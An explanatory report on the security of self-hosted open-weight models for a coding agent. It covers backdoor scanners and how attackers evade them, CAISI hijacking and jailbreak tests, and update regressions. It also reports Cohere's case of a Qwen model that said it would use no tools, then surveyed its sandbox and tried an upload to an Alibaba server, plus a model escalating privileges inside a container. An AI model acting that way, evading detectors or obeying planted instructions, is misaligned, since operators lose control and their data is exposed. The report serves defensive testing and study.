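Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, has the same difficulty with clean models as Astra. It can use a reference checkpoint but doesn't require one. It feeds the model rare and special tokens in various settings, looks for unusual activity inside the network, and searches the output for requests to run programs or download files, without carrying them out. It labels a model "backdoored" if it finds a dangerous request and "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, and is meant to label it "clean" if it finds neither.

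The scanner classed four of the five backdoored files as backdoored and the other as suspicious. It also classed all 17 clean files as suspicious. Rare tokens make clean models behave oddly too, so it always found some weak evidence of a backdoor.

If the engineer gets a "backdoored" verdict, she has good grounds to reject the file, especially because the scanner reports the token and the request it produced, which she can check in a sandbox. A "suspicious" verdict means the scanner didn't find a dangerous request. She can't approve a file on that basis, and a company that rejected every suspicious file would have no models left. Tanveer also refined the rules using some of these files, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

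### Watching for the backdoor at run time

An auditor who can't find the trigger in advance may still be able to notice when it takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activity inside a model as it works. On backdoored test models, the probes distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal work without information about the trigger. They scored above 99%, where 50% is guessing. The software company could run such a probe in its own engine, which it couldn't do with a hosted model. It would have to test the probe on its own copy of Qwen first, because the results may not hold for other model families.

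The same review reports that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. A specialised method that disturbs the model's internal activity during training worked better and didn't require knowing the trigger, but it was tested on only some kinds of backdoor.

### When the planter knows the detector

Most of the results above come from experiments in which the attacker did not try to evade the detector. Real attackers can test their backdoors against a published detector first, just as they can test malicious files against PickleScan.

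Khilar took the role of this attacker and tried to evade the method for reading triggers from weights. Simple evasions mostly failed. The method still found 12 of 14 backdoors when the attacker left the earliest layers unchanged and put the backdoor in later ones. But it found none of 16 when the attacker kept the backdoor out of every layer the method reads and disguised the gap this left. One of the two disguises stopped half of the backdoors from working, but the other didn't impair them.

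In a more direct attack, Khilar made a low detection score part of the training goal. He tried this on two backdoors at four strengths, and the method's top candidate was wrong in all eight models. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models' accuracy on normal questions didn't change. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place among the layers, but other tokens ranked above it when the method combined the results. Reporting a candidate from every layer would have exposed the trigger, though it might also produce many more false alarms.

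Petrowitsch and colleagues found that different methods of comparing two models fail against different evasions. Methods that compare the models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text failed when the attacker trained the suspect model to behave like the original on such text. The weight comparison was largely unaffected by this training, but it failed when the attacker reordered the network's hidden units. Reordering leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but the two sets of weights no longer line up. No single method withstood both evasions. An auditor who uses both kinds of method would catch an attacker who had prepared for only one, but an attacker could presumably combine the evasions.

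Nobody has reported such a test for some detectors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about their classifier, and suggest that one who did might spread the backdoor over more directions. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers, which would make it harder for their scanner to find. Their scanner also looks mainly for fixed phrases, so it might miss a backdoor triggered by a topic or a situation even if the attacker did nothing to evade it.

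### Whether the results carry over to large released models

| Method | What the auditor needs | Tested on | Backdoors found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model package | Models with 0.27 to 14 billion weights | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Reading triggers from weights (Khilar) | Base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Two models with under 0.5 billion weights | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 after correction |
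| Comparison before and after fine-tuning (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Base model | One model with 4 billion weights | Telling word in top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No overall rate |
| Adapter statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 500 labelled adapters per base model | Adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion weights | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra (Zeng and colleagues) | Model package | Edits to three models with 8 to 31 billion weights | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
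| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 (Zeng and colleagues) | Model package | The same models | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Program trained on Lazarus edits (Zeng and colleagues) | Labelled edited and clean models | 66 of the same models | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Neural Sentinel (Tanveer) | Model package, with a reference as an option | 22 files, some of which shaped its rules | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, but all 17 "suspicious" |

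Each method was tested on different backdoors, so the rows aren't a ranking. In nearly every case, the researchers looked for backdoors they had planted themselves. They tended to choose short triggers with obvious effects because those are easy to plant and score.

Attempts to recover triggers have been less successful in harder cases. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by a meaning, such as a particular year, rather than by an exact string. Although their methods used knowledge of the bad behaviour, they recovered the triggers in models with toy backdoors but not in more realistic ones. Khilar cites an earlier public contest in which methods for recovering triggers did about as well as picking sentences at random.

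Backdoors may also be harder to detect in larger models. The largest backdoored model in the table has 31 billion weights, and the leading open-weight models are many times larger. Khilar cites a weight-based detector that separated clean from backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored only 65% at 7 billion, not far above guessing. TrojAI, an American government research programme on backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex ones. A simple rule is easier to hide in a large model because it has more spare capacity. The Lazarus results are more encouraging, since the telltale signs were still present in models with 27 and 31 billion weights, but they concern one kind of edit.

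The way a backdoor gets into a model may matter as much as the model's size. In most of these experiments, the poison made up at least 1% of a short final round of training, and the researchers examined the model immediately afterwards. If a few hundred poisoned web pages enter the first stage of training instead, the model then learns from an enormous amount of other text, so it might remember those pages less exactly. That would weaken a scanner that relies on the model having memorised the poisoned text. None of the detection experiments here tested this.

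If a scanner finds nothing in a popular released model, researchers can't tell whether the model is clean or the scanner missed something, because nobody has a list of the released models that contain backdoors. A detector that recovers a working trigger is more useful here than one that only gives a score, since anyone can test the trigger on the model.

Comparing the model with a reference checkpoint suits the software company best. Subtracting two sets of weights works the same way at any size, and the engineer doesn't have to guess a trigger or a hidden behaviour. It addresses her most immediate worry, the stranger who quantised her copy. It wouldn't help her find a backdoor in Alibaba's own release, because she has no clean original to compare it with. She could run a scanner like Microsoft's on the release or have an AI system inspect the weights. Finding a working trigger would be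 reason enough to reject the model, but if neither method found anything, she should keep the agent's permissions as tight as before.

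## Security tests of released open-weight models

Outside testers of a model released by Alibaba or DeepSeek have no known backdoor to look for, so they can only record what the model does and argue about the cause.

News reports often confuse three different findings: that a model follows malicious instructions a stranger has hidden in its input, that it writes insecure code for an honest user, and that its developer built it to harm the people who run it. The software company's engineer can measure the first two on her own copy of Qwen. The model's answers are poor evidence of the third, because it depends on what people at the developer intended.

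### Agents that obey a stranger

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government, published tests of three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The center downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results apply to organisations that host the models themselves, not to users of DeepSeek's app.

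Some of the tests measured hijacking, which is prompt injection against an agent. The agent received an ordinary task in a simulated environment, and the material it read contained instructions to do something else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

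CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user writes prompts designed to get around the model's refusals. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This gap matters less to the software company, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals anyway. Hijacking is a serious risk for the company because its agent reads other people's code all day.

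Outsiders normally reach closed models through their providers' services, which may add filters, so differences in training may not explain the whole gap. An organisation choosing between a hosted and a self-hosted model would still care about the whole gap. CAISI also has an interest in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates.

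The 12-fold figure describes models from 2025. CAISI's later evaluations dealt mainly with capability and censorship. It found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model up to then, and heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. An engineer can learn little from either result about whether an agent will follow instructions from someone other than its user.

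Someone deploying a model as an agent can test how often it follows instructions planted in the files it reads. They would add a harmless instruction, such as one to create an empty file with a particular name, to the documentation of some test repositories, give the agent ordinary jobs there, and count how often the file appears. Because no user asked for the file, its appearance shows that the agent followed the planted instruction. They should run this test on the quantised copy they will deploy.

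### Insecure code and politically sensitive words

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike published a study of whether the subject of a request affects the security of the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. CrowdStrike ran the full model from the published weights so that filters in DeepSeek's online service couldn't affect the answers. It compared the model with Western models and with a smaller model derived from R1. The researchers gave the models the same programming tasks with and without extra details about who the code was for, some of which were politically sensitive in China. They then used another language model to assess whether the code had security flaws.

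R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt included no such detail. The researchers also asked for an app for members of a Uyghur community. The app looked complete but never checked who was logged in. The same request for a football fan club produced less severe flaws. When the code was for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of the time, while the Western models almost always wrote it.

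An irrelevant word in the prompt made the code less safe, which is roughly how a backdoor behaves. But CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that R1 had learned to treat these subjects as bad while being trained to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that this also affected the code it wrote. The experiment didn't test that explanation. The effect is better established, because a reviewer can confirm from the code that the login check is missing.

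For most companies, the model's ordinary 19% rate of insecure answers is a bigger problem than the increase seen with sensitive words. Even in the Tibet case, the ordinary rate would account for about seven in ten of the insecure answers, so a company that banned the sensitive words would still receive a lot of insecure code. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, a threat-hunting manager at the security firm Forescout sensibly advises companies to scan generated code meant for production systems, whichever model wrote it.

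Alibaba says it added security checks to the coding tests it used in training Qwen4-Max, to reduce flaws such as code injection and broken access controls (The Business Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals*). The company has not released the model's weights, so the engineer can't test it on her servers. Alibaba has promised smaller versions, which she would have to test separately.

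The percentages for R1, which dates from January 2025, shouldn't be applied to a current Qwen model, but the test design is easy to reuse. The engineer could take 50 of her developers' typical tasks, vary the customer's name, country and industry, run each version several times and scan the results. If one kind of customer gets worse code, she has found a real fault, even if she doesn't know its cause.

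### The upload attempt in Cohere's sandbox

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, describes a strange event that occurred while the Canadian company was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August. According to NVIDIA, the model lets developers preview the coming Qwen4 design. It has 125 billion weights in its main network and 51 billion in a lookup memory, and uses 6 billion for each token.

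Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that Cohere ran the model through a Microsoft benchmark in which agents do a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule that detects malicious file downloads. In its reasoning, the text it produces for itself before acting, the model wrote that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read the network's address settings. After that, it tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked.

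The request didn't reach the server because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet. Cohere wrote that on a developer's laptop with normal network access, it would have reached the server before anyone noticed. Running the model locally rather than on a hosted service would make no difference, because the agent's tools send the request from wherever they run.

Cohere's post opens with the belief that data can't leave the building if a company runs the weights on its own servers. In a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Nathan Lambert, who worked on *The ATOM Report*, had made the related point that weights alone can't reveal anything to their creators. Lambert's point still holds for a model that only produces text, but not for an agent whose tools can open network connections.

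Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. At the same rate, a company whose agents make 40,000 calls a working day could see up to two a week. These limits apply to work that resembles Cohere's tests, and a company with different tasks might see more or none.

When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. An investigator can learn almost nothing about a fault this rare from a clean rerun, since nearly every rerun would be clean. The result does show that the prompt alone doesn't reliably cause the behaviour, whereas the trigger of a typical planted backdoor would.

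### Tests that start the command for the model

Waiting for the upload to happen again could have taken hundreds of thousands of calls. Cohere instead gave the model the beginning of the command it had used, let the model finish it, and repeated this hundreds of times.

In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model gave the cloud metadata address, which can supply temporary credentials. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take them, although its sandbox had none to return. After Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

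According to The Indian Express, critics objected that Cohere was now steering the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it arose naturally. They are right that the percentages don't measure natural frequency, because the 23% applies only once the model has started a download command of this exact kind. If an agent started such a command in one call in 1,000, it would contact a watchlisted host about once in 4,300 calls. If it did so in one call in a million, the rate would be about once in 4.3 million calls. Cohere's completions don't show how often agents start these commands.

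Cohere replied that the original upload attempt had happened without any such help. It also published its raw test records on Hugging Face, with a script for reproducing the tests. One researcher who had doubted the story reviewed the records and, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its purpose.

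Other groups soon ran their own tests. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, repeated the completion test under varied conditions and included older models. Forum AI, a newsletter, instead blocked the network, gave agents a web page that refused them access, and watched what they tried next. The measured rate depends heavily on the situation.

| Tester | Situation | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
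| Cohere | Normal benchmark tasks | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Upload attempt in fewer than 1 in 100,000 calls |
| Cohere | Start of a network command supplied | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Watchlisted host in 0.5% of completions |
| Cohere | Start of a command that saves a download | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Watchlisted host in 23% of completions |
| Zenity | Start of a command supplied, in various prompts | Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 completions (0.8%) |
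| Zenity | The same | Two Qwen3.6 models | No Alibaba address |
| Forum AI | A web page refuses access | Qwen3.8-27B | Request to an Alibaba proxy in 74 of 512 runs (14.5%) |

Forum AI's figure should worry operators most, because web pages often refuse access to agents and nobody had started the command for the model. In a separate rerun published on sai.science, Qwen3.8 models also invented addresses, Flash-Next in five of 20 runs and the 27B model in three of 20. There were no uploads in 170 runs, which doesn't contradict Cohere's result because 170 runs are far too few to expect an event this rare.

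### A leftover of training or a deliberate mechanism

Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. It could be an unintended result of training, in which developers put a model in thousands of simulated environments and reward it for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, or fetched blocked pages through a proxy there, the model would learn those addresses and might later produce one on a machine where it makes no sense.

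Several later findings fit this account. Vals AI, which evaluates models, searched its earlier test records and found requests to the Alibaba proxy from three Qwen3.8 models but none from the Qwen3.7 models. The dates in the invented addresses fell in the period when Alibaba may have been training the models. In Forum AI's 74 runs, every address followed the same memorised pattern, and none contained any part of the page the agent was trying to read. Someone who wanted to spy on users would presumably have made the model send information about them.

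Some evidence also supports the deliberate explanation. A careful intruder would also survey a machine, send a harmless test string and check that it arrived before stealing anything. The storage address was on the developer's own cloud, and the model had just generated a statement that it would use no tools, which looks like concealment.

None of this is strong evidence. Alibaba Cloud rents storage to customers, as Amazon does, so an address there doesn't show that Alibaba's model developers would have received the file. A model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to what it will do. In Forum AI's runs, the model typically planned to try "a cache" or "a mirror", and the Alibaba address appeared only in the tool request. Switching off neurons involved in the behaviour made no real difference while the model reasoned, but stopped the requests entirely when done while it wrote the address.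 The model seems to have picked the address out of habit while writing the request. Such a habit can be trained in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't rule out a deliberate mechanism.

Comparing Qwen with other models is more informative. The blog int8 had four models complete 100,000 download commands each. Its Qwen model, the older Qwen3.5-9B, named an OpenAI address about as often as one on Alibaba Cloud, and nobody suspects OpenAI of planting anything in Qwen. GLM-4-9B, from a Chinese developer without a cloud business, also named Alibaba Cloud, at a thirteenth of Qwen's rate. The test also produced 226 requests to the metadata address, but only four of them were for credentials. Programming guides mention that address very often, so Cohere's interpretation of such requests as attempted theft is probably too strong.

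The innocent explanation is much more likely, because a mechanism that works once in 100,000 calls, during unrelated tasks, and sends a test string would be ineffective for spying. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, also judges the behaviour likely to be accidental in light of the follow-up research.

Cohere had a commercial reason to publish, since it sells models to companies and governments as a provider of "sovereign AI" and competes with free models such as Qwen. That motive explains the alarming presentation better than the data, which Cohere released and others have partly reproduced. According to CNA, Alibaba was not available for comment when the story broke, which was outside its business hours. In November, Alibaba announced upgraded security measures with Qwen4-Max, after what The Business Times describes as a series of alarming incidents that had raised concern about open-weight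 models.

### Why tests rarely show intent

A test can show that an agent followed a planted instruction, because the tester wrote the instruction, and that code is insecure, because a reviewer can find the vulnerability. Both findings hold whatever caused the behavior. To show that the developer intended it, a tester would have to rule out every accidental cause, and the same weights can result from accident or design. For example, a developer who wanted to give Tibetan customers insecure code might train a model that behaves just as R1 does.

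Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, made a similar admission in remarks quoted by The Indian Express: "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation." Cohere had seen its own models behave oddly in training, including finding creative ways to break out of their sandboxes. In another offline test, the Qwen model tried to create a disk in memory, which requires administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux trick to gain those rights inside the sandbox. A spy program might do that, but so might an agent that has only learned to get past whatever blocks its task.

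If a model sent real user data, chose the most valuable files and did so only for certain organisations, an accident would be hard to believe. Documents or testimony from the developer, or training examples that taught the behaviour, would be stronger evidence of intent. But most developers keep their training data private, and Willison pointed out in 2025 that without it nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes. Tests therefore can't prove that a developer is honest, and they seldom prove that it is dishonest.

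The engineer can act without settling the question, because even an accidental request reveals the company's network address and the time of the request to the receiving server. If the server starts to answer, whoever controls it can send text that the agent may follow as instructions. A strict egress allowlist blocks the connection if it lists exact addresses rather than a whole cloud service.

Monitoring an agent's network requests as well as its reasoning can reveal connections that the reasoning doesn't mention. In 47 of Forum AI's runs, the agent sent the full address of the page it was reading to a public service that fetches pages for agents, and in 42 of these it mentioned the service in its reasoning beforehand. But it never mentioned Alibaba in the 74 runs where it contacted the proxy, so an engineer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious names would have missed all of those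 connections. An engineer running a Qwen3.8 model can repeat Forum AI's test by having the agent read a page that refuses access and recording each address it tries.

### The US order on DeepSeek

Governments can restrict a supplier without proving what it intended. In October 2026, shortly before Cohere published its findings, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. It also banned them from acquiring DeepSeek products or third-party services developed using DeepSeek, according to The Indian Express.

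It is unclear whether this applies to weights that an agency has downloaded and runs itself. The ban on acquisition could be read as covering only purchases, while an order to remove "products" from government systems could easily include a model file on a government server. Cohere called on governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI apply to models running on their own computers. It wanted companies to treat open-weight models like any other program from the internet, but did not ask for full regulation of them.

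An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on an isolated server sends no documents to DeepSeek, so the main objection to the company's app doesn't apply. The vulnerability to hijacking and the insecure code that CAISI and CrowdStrike measured would remain, since both tested weights they had downloaded. An order limited to DeepSeek's online services would not address either problem.

An order that did cover the weights would be harder to follow. DeepSeek has published smaller models made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and other developers have built on those. An agency would have to decide how far removed a model can be from DeepSeek's own and still count as a DeepSeek product, then find out which of its suppliers' models count. The order as reported does not cover the software company's Qwen model. But to sell its software to a civilian agency, the company might have to show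 that no DeepSeek model had been used to write it, which it could do only if it had kept records of every model its developers used.

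## Experiments on what breaks when a model is updated

Alibaba keeps releasing new Qwen models, and the software company will eventually want one because it writes better code or fixes a fault in the old one. The new model may fail at tasks the old one could do, even if it scores higher on benchmarks.

### Negative flips

Suppose the engineer tries both models on 1,000 cases taken from her developers' work. The old model gets 800 right and the new one gets 850. The new model solves 110 cases that the old one got wrong, but it also fails 60 that the old one got right, which are called negative flips (800 + 110 − 60 = 850).

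She can't work out the number of flips from the two totals. The new model fails on 150 cases, and the old model could have got any number of those right, from none to all 150. To count the flips, she has to keep the result of every case and compare the two versions case by case.

An average weights every case equally, but a program that uses the model may depend on only one kind of case. For example, a script might use the agent's list of changed files to update customers' support tickets. If most of the 60 failures affect that list, the script stops working, and the 110 gains elsewhere don't help the people who rely on it.

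Some researchers calculate the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, which gives 6% here, and others calculate it as a share of the cases the old model got right, which gives 7.5%.

### Flips measured in real updates

In *MUSCLE*, an early Apple study of language model updates, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for the same tasks on old and new base models and compared the results. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, Llama 2 scored almost the same as Llama 1, but about a tenth of the answers went from right to wrong. Microsoft's Phi 1.5 scored 37 points higher than Phi 1, and far fewer answers went from right to wrong, partly because Phi 1 had answered only a third of the questions correctly and so had few right answers to lose.

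*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly (29%). The models had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning, so many answers were probably close to guesses. Qwen3 also failed 40 of the 296 short Python problems that Qwen2.5 had solved (14%), but only 31 of the 1,196 school mathematics problems (3%).

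Some flips are accidents, because a model that usually gets a question right can still miss it once. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each of 2,000 questions ten times and counted a question as worse only if its score fell by more than the normal variation between runs. The models were quantised copies running on one graphics card. A check that shuffled the version labels showed that chance could explain the number of questions that got worse for Qwen, but not for Llama.

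The most careful measurement, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026), covers hosted models. It put 900 questions to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, 50 times each. It counted a question as worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. Shuffling the labels produced no false changes. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes fail, so easier work would probably show less change in either direction.

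| Study | Update | Test | Change in average score, points | Share of all questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | +0.2 | 10.3% |
| Echterhoff and colleagues | Phi 1 to 1.5 | HellaSwag | +37.4 | 2.5% |
| Sheng and Lu | Qwen2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 12.2% |
| Cacioli | Qwen2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.8 | 12.7% |
| Cacioli | Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | +1.6 | 10.3% |
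| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 6.0% |
| Xu and Wu | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 8.3% |

Running each case only once is a poor way to find these changes. When Xu and Wu picked one run at random per question and model, they saw 175 apparent negative flips, but only 87 of these were confirmed declines, and the single runs missed another 115 confirmed declines. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question already give fairly stable scores, so the engineer doesn't need 50.

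An update can also worsen one measure while leaving overall accuracy about the same. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) built a self-hosted assistant for scientific literature and tested it with several open-weight models. It answered 86.9% of 199 questions correctly with a Qwen3.6 model and 87.4% with a Qwen3.8 model, a difference well within the noise. But the average share of claims in its answers that a checking program could match to a retrieved passage fell from 62.7% with Qwen3.6 to 54.0% with Qwen3.8.

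The same experiment supports testing a new model inside the application that will use it. Without any tools, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered slightly more questions correctly than Qwen3.8, but inside the assistant it scored only 56.3%.

### New weights and old prompts

A new release may include new weights and a new chat template, and may require a newer engine. If the engineer installs them all together and something fails, she won't know which one caused the failure, so she should change one part at a time wherever the old and new parts still work together.

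Prompts that developers adjusted by trial and error for the old model may work less well with new weights, but the average loss seems to be small. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested system prompts tuned for one model on others, and accuracy was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than with the receiving model's ordinary prompt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that prompts cut down to the minimum for one model usually worked on others too, although one made for a Qwen-2.5 model worked on none of the other five models.

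Output formats break more visibly. The software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month before Anthropic retired the model. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), Casey, Roberts and colleagues report rejecting both gpt-oss models early because neither reliably produced XML, the structured text format the product expects. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until they added examples of correct output to the prompt, after which it answered more questions correctly than Haiku had. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) also describes a broken format as more likely than worse reasoning and easier to detect automatically. The engineer can pass every test answer to the program that will read it and count the rejections.

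When an agent's model is replaced during a project that lasts weeks, the new model also inherits the records of the earlier work. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, replaced the model partway through series of shopping, travel-planning and search tasks, and found that the new model copied habits from the old one's records. A strong model that inherited a weak model's history did worse than it would have with its own. When a Qwen model with 27 billion weights took over from one with 4 billion, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks, or 29.9% if it received only summaries of the earlier work.

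In the opposite direction, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 28.6% of the tasks when it inherited the larger model's full records and 14.7% when it inherited summaries. The software company should therefore summarise the old agent's records if it upgrades in the middle of a project, but pass on the stronger model's records in full if it has to go back to the weaker one. The engineer can check the effect in advance by running the same task with an empty history and with an inherited one.

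### Tokenizers, templates and tool calls

A changed tokenizer splits the same text into different tokens. Mistral's version 0.3 only added 768 tokens to the end of the old list, as Sheng and Lu note, so the old token numbers kept their meaning. Llama 3 replaced Llama 2's list of 32,000 tokens with an unrelated list of 128,256. After a switch from Llama 2 to Llama 3, a filter that blocks certain token numbers would block the wrong words, and a prompt that just fitted a length limit might no longer fit. A mismatched chat template causes different problems, such as stray markers in the answers or a model that keeps generating text after its answer is complete.

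The engineer can look for these problems without running the model. She converts a few dozen saved conversations with both the old and new files, then compares the resulting text and token counts. Some differences are normal, but the new text should still contain every message, with the markers the new model's developer specifies.

Tool calls depend on the engine recognising the exact format in which a model writes them. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) tested five Qwen2.5-Coder models with a mismatched setting. The engine recognised no tool calls, although the largest model had written one in up to 80 of 100 cases. To the user, the model appears unable to use tools. Sometimes an engine doesn't fully support a new model's format at first. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) reports that tool calls from gpt-oss worked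 through only one of vLLM's interfaces, because the usual chat interface didn't yet support the model's format.

The engineer can catch this by giving the model a small job for each tool and comparing the number of tool requests in its raw output with the number the engine recognised. She should also count empty answers. When Fischer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b five documents with each question, the model ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

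### Quantisation and engine updates

A quantised copy of the new model may lose different abilities from a quantised copy of the old one. Cacioli ran every model in the same 5-bit format and leaves open whether the results for individual questions would hold in other formats. The engineer can compare the quantised file with the full-precision release on the same cases, using a rented machine if the full-precision release doesn't fit on her servers. Testing the quantised file itself also matters because some backdoors appear only after quantisation.

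Mismatched settings can make a model output nonsense. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) describes a case in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM in which a user converted a model to one number format but built the engine for another, which made it output wrong tokens. Of the engine bugs studied, 23% came from managing configurations and 29% from adapting to different environments, such as hardware and drivers. Running a few dozen questions with known answers after every engine or driver update would reveal a fault as severe as the TensorRT-LLM one.

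Smaller differences are harder to interpret because the engine can give different answers to the same prompt. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order when the server is busier, and rounding then changes the sum slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer diverges. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting at which the engine always picks the most likely token. The engineer should first run the old system twice and compare the results. If two runs of the old engine disagree on 2% of cases, a 2% difference after an engine update is not evidence that the update changed anything.

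An agent varies even more, since its tools may return different results each time. *Chronicle* records an agent's model calls and tool results, so that a test can rerun selected steps and take the others from the recording. For six recorded failures, replaying every step from the recording reproduced each run identically 20 times. This works well for testing a change in the surrounding code, but a new model may try to open a file that the old one never opened, and the recording won't contain the result.

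### Adapters and search components

An adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained on. One made for Qwen2.5-7B won't load on Qwen3-8B because the layers have different sizes. Llama 3 and 3.1 have layers of the same size, so a Llama 3 adapter would probably load on Llama 3.1 without an error, but it would apply corrections meant for different weights. The engineer should set the engine to reject any adapter whose recorded base model hash doesn't match the installed model's, and retrain the adapter for each new base.

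Fine-tuning adds maintenance work when a model is replaced. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined thousands of code changes on GitHub in which developers moved away from hosted models that the provider had retired. The median change added 6 lines for applications that only used prompts, 63 for agents and 693 for applications with a fine-tuned model. These developers had to switch by a deadline, whereas a company running an open-weight model locally can keep its old model and adapter for as long as it likes.

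Many agents use a separate program to find relevant documents or code, and replacing it can also cause flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced an older search method with three newer ones and looked at questions for which the new method no longer found a relevant passage. Only 15–21% of these questions went from a right answer to a wrong one, largely because the model had already been answering most of the others incorrectly. Testing only the search component would therefore exaggerate the damage.

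### Security regressions

An update can make the agent less secure without lowering any score the engineer watches. Ordinary coding tests check whether a program gives the right output, so code that also lets an attacker into the database can pass. These tests also don't check whether the model follows instructions planted by strangers or refuses requests it ought to refuse.

There is little evidence from before-and-after studies. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) checked several Claude models by hand. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed the model, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain the failure. Newer models can also be stricter about refusing. Some returned empty data because of security concerns where an older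 model had filled it in, which would break a program that expected the data.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured compliance under pressure when an agent moves from one model to another. The rate was 97.1% with Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM, so switching models changed it by at most 3.3 percentage points. No study seems to track refusals, resistance to injected instructions and secure coding together across successive releases of an open-weight model.

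An organisation's own fine-tuning is also an update and, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their guidance, it can weaken safeguards. If the software company trains the agent on its old code, the agent may learn the insecure habits in that code. If every training example shows the agent following the instructions in the text it reads, it gets no practice in ignoring a stranger's instructions. The agent's coding score could still rise in both cases, because it would write code in the company's style.

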